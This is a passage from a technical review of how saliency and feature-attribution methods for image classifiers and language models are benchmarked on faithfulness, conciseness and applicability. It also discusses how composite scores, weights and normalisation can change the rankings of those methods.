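For most methods, nobody has written down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues instead use ΔEF, the absolute difference between the EF of the gradient and the EF of the map. The table gives results for a small convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. All values are multiplied by 10,000, and the last two columns are for a version of the network with a smoothed ReLU.

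| Method | EF, ReLU | ΔEF, ReLU | EF, smoothed | ΔEF, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The apparent trade-off in the ReLU columns follows from the definition of ΔEF. For any map smoother than the gradient, EF and ΔEF add up to the gradient's EF, as 0.286 and 0.104 do for SmoothGrad. Such a map therefore can't lower one without raising the other, whatever it shows about the network.

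ΔEF is also a weak measure of faithfulness because shifting or rotating a map does not change it, a property Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. Shifting the gradient map sideways, with wraparound at the edges, would leave ΔEF at zero even though the map would then highlight the wrong pixels. The full explanation gap would detect this error. Under both measures, the plain gradient also counts as perfectly faithful, even where it gives no credit to a function's only variable.

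Some methods perform poorly on both measures. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, guided backpropagation had a higher EF than the plain gradient (0.294 versus 0.263) and a ΔEF of 0.031.

The smoothed network provides better evidence about whether the conflict is unavoidable. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that sharper changes in a network's output make its gradient maps grainier when neighbouring input values are similar, as they are in images. On this account, the grain is a product of how the network works, and much of it comes from the sharp bend in the ReLU. They replaced the ReLU with

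softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz))

which rounds off the bend and approaches the ReLU as β grows. With β = 0.9, the EF of the plain gradient fell by almost half, from 0.390 to 0.202, while its explanation gap stayed at zero. EF also tended to rise with β on all four of their main datasets, with ten training runs on each.

A map can become smoother without becoming less faithful if the model becomes smoother too. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network. The experiment also doesn't show how smoothing the model affects its accuracy, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy for each dataset to compensate for ReLU networks learning faster.

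### Comparing maps of different sizes

A benchmark can create an apparent conflict between faithfulness and conciseness by letting larger maps keep more of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* demonstrates this for language models. It examines a test in which each token has an attribution sᵢ between 0 and 1. The test keeps token i with probability sᵢ and otherwise replaces its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, with zeros. The score is

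soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the model's probabilities for the next token before and after this change, and D₀ is the same distance when every token is zeroed. A score of 1 means that the kept tokens fully reproduce the original output. Soft comprehensiveness instead removes each token with probability sᵢ and divides the resulting distance by D₀.

The sufficiency test keeps, on average, as many tokens as the attributions add up to, which favours methods that generally assign high values. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, a random map kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and scored only 0.089.

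The proposed correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a fixed value π. For example, two tokens with attributions of 0.81 and 0.25 have an average of 0.53. To compare this map with others at π = 0.7, the tester sets α = 0.5, which changes the values to 0.9 and 0.5 and keeps the tokens' ranking the same. The tester repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

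The table compares the original scores with the corrected ones. The first two columns of numbers and the times are for Llama on film reviews. The corrected scores are averages over five datasets and two models, Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one token's representation at a time. ReAGent uses a second language model to propose replacement words. Grad-ELLM, which the same paper introduces, combines gradients with attention.

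| Method | Words kept | Original sufficiency | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 80 | 0.132 | 0.40 | 0.64 | – |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 6.45 |
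| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 45.20 |
| ReAGent | – | – | 0.44 | 0.63 | 17.50 |

The original scores largely follow the number of words kept. After the correction, the random map comes last on sufficiency, and all the real methods except ReAGent score almost the same.

The correction works less well for comprehensiveness, where the random map still ties with attention and Value Zeroing. Grad-ELLM's lead there also depends heavily on one dataset, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. With one of the two models, it scored 2.40 on BoolQ and below 0.8 on every other dataset. Without BoolQ, it would have come fourth for that model.

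Squaring a map usually lowers its entropy but, as with deletion and insertion, doesn't change its corrected score, because the original and squared maps can each be raised to a power that gives the same values.

Grad-ELLM is a less artificial example of explanations becoming more concise without becoming less faithful. The method normally rescales attention to spread it over more tokens, but the paper also tests the original, more concentrated attention. The tests removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how often the predicted class differed from the original prediction. With Llama, the concentrated version did better on both deletion (0.284 against 0.269, where higher is better in this version of the test) and insertion (0.158 against 0.175, where lower is better). With Mistral, the two versions were nearly equal.

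However, the attribution methods beat the random map only when π was above about one half, so a user who wants only a tenth of the text could get evidence no better than a random selection. The researchers can't tell whether the models need about half the text to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

### Access, computation and faithfulness

Methods that need only a model's outputs work on the most architectures, but Schuster and Boge argue that they are less faithful because they observe the model only from the outside. Their explanations may therefore reflect correlations in the data or artefacts of the method instead of the model's reasoning.

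Whether this loss is unavoidable depends on what the map should describe. Two networks could compute the 0.6 max(a, b) in the four-patch score differently:

- Network 1 computes 0.6(a + (1 − a)b), so it uses b only if a is missing.
- Network 2 computes 0.6(b + (1 − b)a), so it uses a only if b is missing.

On the complete image, the 0.6 comes from a in Network 1 and from b in Network 2. But the two networks give the same output for every combination of patches, so a method that uses only outputs must return the same map for both. That map can't correctly describe both computations, however many times the method runs the networks. This isn't a problem if the map is only meant to predict how the output responds to changes in the input, because the networks respond identically.

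Methods that need only a network's outputs have had mixed results on faithfulness. RISE, one such method, beat the methods designed for each architecture on wafer maps when removed parts were replaced with zeros, and Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as their standard of faithfulness. Removal tests may favour RISE and occlusion, though, because both also work by removing parts of the input. RISE did badly on the DiFull grids, where the tester knows which photographs cannot affect the output.

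ReAGent's low scores in the table above are weak evidence for Schuster and Boge's claim. The researchers ran ReAGent with only two probes and at most 32 steps because it is slow, which may explain the low scores. Schuster and Boge also cite a finding that gradient-based methods are more robust than model-agnostic ones. But robustness is different from faithfulness, since random sampling can make a map unstable even if the method is right on average.

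Grad-CAM is more widely applicable than CAM and no less faithful, since the two methods give identical maps wherever CAM can be used. Unlike CAM, it also doesn't require rebuilding the network. Rebuilding VGG-16 for CAM raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

More computation doesn't reliably improve faithfulness. With Llama, Value Zeroing took about 140 times as long as Grad-ELLM and had no clear advantage. Results from an earlier image benchmark had raised the same doubt. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 methods on eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each.

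The main example was DeepLIFT and a related method, DeepSHAP. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and carries the differences back through the network. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images to approximate Shapley values. Despite its stronger theory and additional computation, DeepSHAP did not necessarily do better, and results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. The networks were all convolutional and no larger than ResNet-18, so the results are mainly of historical interest to people working with transformers.

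Extra computation may not help if it brings a method closer to a quantity that the test does not measure. Exact Shapley values for the four-patch image require 16 runs of the model, one for each set of patches, while occlusion requires five. Yet occlusion does better on the correlation test with single removals.

Slow methods are also harder to check. To measure robustness, Gevaert and colleagues recomputed the map for 50 slightly altered copies of each image. At the speeds that Nishankar and colleagues measured, this would take about 1.5 seconds per image for Grad-CAM and nine minutes for occlusion.

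### Twelve methods on bird photographs

Wan and colleagues measured several criteria at once on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They compared 12 variants of class activation mapping on four measures:

- **Size** is the share of pixels above a threshold, where lower means more concise.
- **Confidence drop** is how much the model's confidence falls when the highest-ranked pixels become zero, where higher means more faithful.
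- **Instability** is how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, where lower is better.
- **Time** is the average number of milliseconds per map.

| Method | Size | Confidence drop | Instability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinerCAM | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.177 | 74 |
| KPCA-CAM | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.079 | 36 |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, XGradCAM and ShapleyCAM | 0.230 | 0.177 | 0.132 | 67–108 |
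| AblationCAM | 0.262 | 0.175 | 0.115 | 3,844 |
| FEM | 0.272 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.281 | 0.162 | 0.099 | 119 |
| LayerCAM | 0.283 | 0.156 | 0.096 | 90 |
| EigenCAM | 0.299 | 0.088 | 0.172 | 887 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.341 | 0.158 | 0.099 | 4,814 |

The four methods that share a row have identical scores on everything except time, so they probably produced the same maps. This would happen if the gradient were constant across each feature map, as it is in networks with an averaging layer directly before the output. If the maps are the same, the differences in time, which ranges from 67 to 108 milliseconds, may be due only to the software.

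Wan and colleagues think the results reflect inherent trade-offs and suggest that very concise maps may miss secondary features. FinerCAM fits this description, but its loss is small. It highlights less than half as much of the image as Grad-CAM, and its confidence drop is only 6% lower. Conciseness and faithfulness have a positive rank correlation of 0.43 across the nine rows, though that is too few to rule out chance. The results give no sign that better maps need more time, since AblationCAM and ScoreCAM took at least 35 times as long as Grad-CAM and were no more faithful.

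Wan and colleagues also tested six concept bottleneck models on the same dataset. These networks score an image on named concepts, such as "red wing", then predict its class from those scores. One of the newer models, VLG-CBM, did better than an earlier one, LFCBM, on all four criteria, so its better design avoided any trade-off LFCBM seemed to face. It activated fewer concepts (43% against 46%), and its confidence fell much more when the researchers zeroed the most influential ones (0.84 against 0.30). It was also more stable and added 6% to the running time instead of 73%.

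The relationship between conciseness and stability is less certain. FinerCAM has the smallest maps and is the least stable, but KPCA-CAM has the second smallest and is the most stable. Ways of making a map smaller also differ in how much computation they need. Raising a threshold takes almost none, while searching for a small set that preserves the output, as LiMA does, can take hundreds of model runs.

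When evidence is redundant, however, the smallest sufficient set can't always be stable. In the four-patch image, {a, c} and {b, c} both restore the full score. A fixed rule for ties would make repeated runs agree, but a slight change in lighting could break the tie. If one change makes a worth 0.59 and b worth 0.60, and another reverses these values, a method that looks for the highest-scoring pair has to switch from {b, c} to {a, c}, although the model's output is the same in both cases. A map that keeps a, b and c would not change, but it contains one more patch than it needs to restore the score.

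## Combining the criteria into one score

Existing methods rarely lead on all three criteria. A benchmark with a single winner must therefore combine its measures into one score, and how it combines them can affect the ranking as much as the measurements do.

### From raw measures to a ranking

Before combining the measures, a tester has to give them all the same direction, so that a higher score is better on each. For instance, the tester can subtract the area under the deletion curve from 1 before averaging the result with the area under the insertion curve. The right direction for conciseness is open to dispute, because not every user wants concise maps.

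Normalisation then puts the measures on a common scale. The min-max version gives the worst method 0, the best method 1 and every other method

z = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

The result depends on the scale used. In the timings by Nishankar and colleagues, a map took 0.03 seconds with Grad-CAM, 0.67 with RISE and 11.0 with occlusion. RISE gets a normalised score of 0.94 if the tester uses seconds, close to Grad-CAM's 1, but 0.47 if the tester takes the logarithm of the times first. Ranks avoid this problem but discard the size of the differences, since RISE would come second of the three whether it took 0.04 seconds or 10.9.

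The remaining choices are the weights and the formula for combining the scores. The simplest formula is the weighted mean, Σ wᵢzᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. Low scores pull a harmonic mean down more, and some composite scores subtract a penalty.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A benchmark scores methods A, B and C from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and later adds a fourth method, D. The last four columns give composite scores, with the best in each in bold.

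| Method | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Applicability | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Min-max, without D | Min-max, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.567 | **0.660** | 0.417 | **0.709** |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.633** | 0.620 | **0.528** | 0.667 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.333 | 0.476 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.167 | 0.300 | – | 0.000 |

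B ranks first with equal weights, and A ranks first if faithfulness gets a weight of 0.6. The last two columns both use min-max normalisation and equal weights, but adding D moves A ahead of B even though their scores on the criteria have not changed. D beats no method on any criterion, so adding it provides no evidence about whether A or B is better.

The reversal happens because min-max normalisation divides each score by the range of its criterion. Without D, the ranges are 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.4 for each of the others, so equal weights on the normalised scores amount to weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on the raw ones. D widens the range of conciseness to 0.7 and that of applicability to 0.9, which changes the raw weights to 0.57, 0.24 and 0.19, although the benchmark still describes them as equal. Fixed end points, such as the score of a random map and the highest possible score,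 would keep the weights the same with or without D.

Averaging ranks would have kept B ahead of A here, but adding methods can reverse that order too. Suppose we add two methods that are worse than A on every criterion and beat B only on faithfulness. B then drops from second to fourth on faithfulness, and its average rank goes from 1.67 to 2.33. A's average rank stays at 2, so A now ranks first overall.

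### MSI, COSE and Compare-xAI

Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), which Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) propose in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, combines faithfulness and conciseness by subtraction:

MSI = base score − mask penalty

A threshold α divides each map into highlighted pixels and the rest. The mask penalty is the highlighted share of the image, and the base score is

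½ [(Show(> α) − Show(≤ α)) + (AUC_show − AUC_hide)]

Show(> α) is the network's accuracy when its input contains only the highlighted pixels, and Show(≤ α) is its accuracy when the input contains only the others. The two AUC terms are its average accuracy as the tester inserts or deletes the highlighted pixels in order of importance.

The penalty is there because ordinary insertion and deletion scores can fail to reflect how much of the image a map highlights. In one example, two maps of the same handwritten digit had insertion scores of 0.981 and 0.986 and base scores of 0.864 and 0.868. But one highlighted 25% of the image and the other 89%, so their MSI scores were 0.617 and −0.019.

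The formula has no explicit weights, but highlighting another tenth of the image lowers the combined score as much as losing 0.1 of the base score. The table shows the effect on digits with added noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. KPCA-CAM is a variant of class activation mapping, and LAX is a small add-on network that Singh and colleagues trained to produce maps.

| Data and method | Base score | Mask penalty | MSI |
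|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.418 | 0.091 |
| Digits, KPCA-CAM | 0.316 | 0.187 | 0.128 |
| Photographs, Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.599 | −0.225 |
| Photographs, LAX | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 |

On both datasets, the method with the lower base score has the higher MSI because it highlights less of the image. As with entropy, squaring a map's values would lower the penalty without changing the ranking of its pixels, so some of Grad-CAM's penalty may reflect only how its values are spread between 0 and 1.

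COSE, by Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), combines two properties that pull in opposite directions. Consistency is the average structural similarity between the maps of an image and an altered copy when the network's prediction stays the same. If the alteration is a flip or a rotation, the tester reverses it on the map before comparing. Sensitivity is the average of 1 minus the similarity when the prediction changes, either because of the alteration or because the tester uses a version of the network from earlier in its training. The composite is their harmonic mean:

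COSE = 2 × sensitivity × consistency / (sensitivity + consistency)

Daroya and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to combine consistency and sensitivity so that a method needs both for a high score. A method that returned the same grey square for every image would have a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The arithmetic mean of these is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.

The comparison covered seven methods, eight networks and five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest overall score, 64.7%, and came first in 65% of the settings. BlurIG, a version of integrated gradients that follows a path of increasingly blurred images, was close behind with 63.2%. Despite its high overall score, Grad-CAM scored only 44.0% for bird photographs on ResNet-50, compared with 60.1% for integrated gradients. The broad areas it highlights may be too coarse to show the small differences between bird species.

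A high COSE does not show that a map highlights the right evidence. Suppose a method returned one fixed picture for each predicted class. Its maps would stay the same when a change in brightness did not affect the prediction, and would change whenever the prediction did, but they would not show which pixels the network used.

Compare-xAI, a benchmark mostly of tests on small tables of data, keeps the detail behind its composite. Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues applied more than 16 explanation algorithms to 22 tests, each scored from 0 to 1. In one test, a model outputs 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm passes if it gives the two symptoms equal importance. The results have three levels:

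- Researchers can see the score for every test.
- Practitioners see five averages, for fidelity, fragility (resistance to deliberate manipulation), stability, simplicity and stress (performance on large or sparse data).
- Newcomers see one number, the plain average of those five, which the benchmark calls comprehensibility.

A single score hides how much an algorithm's results vary between categories. Half of the algorithms scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on comprehensibility, which makes them look similar, but the gap between an algorithm's best and worst categories averaged 72 percentage points. The tests also differed between algorithms. An algorithm was eligible for about 12 on average, depending on which models it could explain, so part of the difference between two composite scores may come from the choice of tests.

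Averaging by category also creates hidden weights. Belaid and colleagues' examples include six tests of fidelity and one of fragility. If these were all the tests in the two categories, the fragility test would count as much as the six fidelity tests together.

### LATEC

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark designed partly in response to such averages. It applies 20 metrics to 17 methods, three of which are based on attention. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure conciseness, which is called complexity in the benchmark. The inputs are images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent an object by points on its surface. Each kind of input has three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer. LATEC covers 7,560 combinations of method, metric,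 network and dataset, with 50 inputs scored in each.

Klein and colleagues object to the usual practice of normalising a few metrics and averaging them. With few metrics, one outlier can decide the result. The average also mixes quantities that mean different things, such as correlations and distances, some of which have no upper limit. And it discards the disagreement between metrics, which is useful information about a method.

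Their own scheme has four steps:

1. For each metric, network and dataset, take the median score over the inputs.
2. Average these medians over the networks and datasets for one kind of input.
3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. For each criterion, report the mean, median and standard deviation of a method's ranks.

The standard deviation is the most useful addition to the mean rank. For faithfulness on point clouds, expected gradients and raw attention weights both had a mean rank of 8.0 among 14 methods. The standard deviation was 3.2 for expected gradients but 5.4 for raw attention, which ranked in the top three on five metrics and 11th or lower on the other six. The mean rank alone would make both methods look mediocre and hide how sharply raw attention's rank varies between metrics.

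The scheme never merges the criteria, so a method can't make up for poor faithfulness with a concise map. It still averages ranks over metrics, and adding or removing methods can still reverse the order of others.

The metrics' rankings differed most for faithfulness. Their average standard deviation was 2.9 and 3.0 on the two convolutional point-cloud networks, compared with about 3.2 for random rankings of 11 methods. For medical scans on a ResNet-18, it was 3.1, compared with 4.0 for random rankings of 14 methods. Agreement also varied by method. In tests on images, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in a large majority of cases for expected gradients, but in only about 27% for occlusion and DeepLIFT.

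Rankings carried over well between datasets of the same kind. They also carried over between networks for most methods, but not for relevance propagation or the class activation methods. On images, Grad-CAM ranked third of 14 for faithfulness on convolutional networks and between ninth and tenth of 17 on transformers. This fits Nishankar and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM transfers poorly, although they measured localisation.

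The kind of input mattered much more. Expected gradients ranked first for faithfulness on images with both types of network, but last of 11 on point clouds with convolutional networks, where it was also next to last for robustness. The paper's claim that the method is consistently among the best therefore holds better for images and scans than for point clouds. LIME ranked last on images but joint second on point clouds. Its low rank on images may be partly due to its settings, since it estimated the importance of 196 patches from only 10 masked copies. But it used the same number of copies for the 1,024 points of a point cloud, so its success there is hard to explain.

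The three conciseness metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because Grad-CAM and attention maps score as complex even though they look focused and free of noise. This is probably because none of the three metrics, which include entropy and the Gini index, depends on where the highlighted pixels are. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they measure what a viewer would call simple.

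The table gives LATEC's ranks for images on convolutional networks, where 1 is the best of 14. The last column is a plain average of the three ranks, which LATEC does not calculate.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 8 | 1 | 5.3 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 2 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 2 | 12 | 5.7 |
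| Relevance propagation | 11.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

Expected gradients ranks first on faithfulness and ties for first on robustness, but it ranks third on average because of metrics that the benchmark's designers distrust. Relevance propagation ties with Grad-CAM on average despite ranking far below it on faithfulness.

### Objections to a composite score

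A composite can let a good score on one criterion offset an unfaithful map, as the tie between relevance propagation and Grad-CAM illustrates. This is more serious than an ordinary compromise, because a concise, reproducible picture of the wrong evidence is worse than no picture if someone acts on it. A harmonic mean limits such offsetting when a score is close to zero, but a method with 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.9 for the other two criteria still gets 0.54, ahead of a method with 0.5 for all three. The harmonic mean also needs scores that can't be negative, which rules out SaCo and the base score of MSI unless the tester rescales them. Any composite without a separate minimum for faithfulness therefore still has this problem.

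Choosing weights is a value judgement, and a single score hides it. Equal weights are no more neutral than others, since they make a gain of 0.1 in conciseness count as much as a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness. A defender of single scores can reply that nobody can choose between A and B without such a judgement, and that published weights are easier to criticise than a reader's unstated ones. This is a good reply if the benchmark also publishes the separate scores, so that readers can apply their own weights. It is weaker for composites like MSI, where the trade-off between criteria is built into the formula and easy to miss.

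Averaging correlated metrics counts the same quality more than once. If the invented benchmark had three faithfulness measures that all gave the faithfulness scores in the table, a plain average over the five measures would give faithfulness a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each, and A would win. In LATEC, a plain average over all 20 metrics would give faithfulness 55% of the weight and conciseness 15%, simply because researchers have invented more faithfulness metrics.

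Averaging within each criterion first would balance the criteria against each other, but not the metrics within each criterion. Klein and colleagues found that insertion, deletion and a similar test called pixel flipping tend to rank methods alike, while ROAD correlates negatively with them. The three similar tests can then outweigh ROAD in the average, even if ROAD handles unfamiliar images better. Klein and colleagues address this by including many different metrics, but a larger collection may contain more near-duplicates.

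Compare-xAI instead admits only one test for each requirement. For example, it leaves out a test of one mathematical property because algorithms fail it for the same reason they fail another test, which is that they depend on the data distribution. Selecting tests by the cause of failure is better than dropping every metric that correlates with another, because two metrics that agree on all existing methods may still disagree on a new one.

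Developers can also tune a method, or the test itself, to the composite. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in the position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn both of evaluators who adjust settings until they get the result they want and of explanations optimised for a metric at the expense of the model's actual reasoning. LAX is a useful case because its developers are open about training it towards MSI. Its training minimises

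classification error on the masked image + λ × entropy of the mask

while the original network stays fixed. The two terms correspond to the two parts of MSI, so LAX's lead on that score is partly built in. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, LAX had the best insertion score of six methods (0.74) but the second-worst deletion score (0.58, against 0.38 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better). Singh and colleagues put this down to redundant evidence in the photographs.

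LAX's training also uses the true labels rather than the network's predictions, so on misclassified images its masks show counterfactual evidence, as LiMA's did for CLIP's errors. The test can also be tuned, because Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold α that gives the highest MSI.

LAX's training targets both parts of the composite at once. This weakens the argument that developers should optimise for a good measure and that a composite is harder to exploit than a single metric because a method has to satisfy every part. A better safeguard is to judge a method on tests it was not trained for, with settings fixed in advance. LATEC fixed its settings this way, adjusting its metrics before the ranking analysis and leaving them unchanged afterwards.

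### Alternatives to a single score

A benchmark can require a minimum faithfulness score and compare only the methods that meet it. This prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for very low faithfulness, but the result can depend heavily on the cut-off. With a minimum of 0.55 in the invented example, A and B remain, and B wins on the other two criteria. With a minimum of 0.65, only A remains. Some tests have a less arbitrary cut-off, such as zero in SaCo, which is the expected score of a random map. Ranks don't provide such a cut-off, because the best of 17 methods may still be unfaithful. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that LATEC compares methods without establishing how faithful any of them is. Faithfulness tests also disagree with each other, so which methods meet the minimum can depend on the test used.

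A profile shows all the scores side by side but leaves the decision to the reader. This lets a radiologist and a developer interpret the same results differently. Deciding becomes difficult with 22 test scores, which is why Compare-xAI has its three levels. The five category averages are a reasonable compromise because they make an algorithm's weak point easy to see.

The Pareto front needs no weights or normalisation. It excludes a method only if another method is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the invented example, A, B and C are on the front and D is not, and adding D changes nothing for the other three. In LATEC's ranks for images on convolutional networks, the front consists of the six methods in the table and excludes the other eight of the 14. A method can be on the front even if it does poorly on faithfulness. Relevance propagation ranks 11.5 for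 faithfulness but stays on the front because no method beats it on robustness and only two beat it on conciseness.

The front also grows as a benchmark adds criteria, because a method needs only one strength to stay on it. Belaid and colleagues found it impractical to compare methods fully on every test, running time, supported models and types of output, so they plot the front for only the comprehensibility score and running time. Keeping time separate prevents speed from offsetting wrong explanations. However, the comprehensibility score is still a composite, with the hidden weights described above.

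Users can also set the weights to suit their purpose. Seth and Sankarapu argue that evaluation should adapt to the different priorities of fields such as healthcare and finance. Someone investigating a single misdiagnosis might give faithfulness most of the weight, while someone who needs maps for a million images might care more about running time. People could choose the weights after seeing the results, so a study should fix them beforehand.

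If the purpose is uncertain, a benchmark can report how the winner changes with the weights. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for language models, varying the importance of privacy relative to explainability. In the invented example, if the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, A comes first when faithfulness has a weight above 0.5, and C comes first when applicability has a weight above about 0.45. A user who can't choose a precise weight for faithfulness may still know whether it should be more than half.
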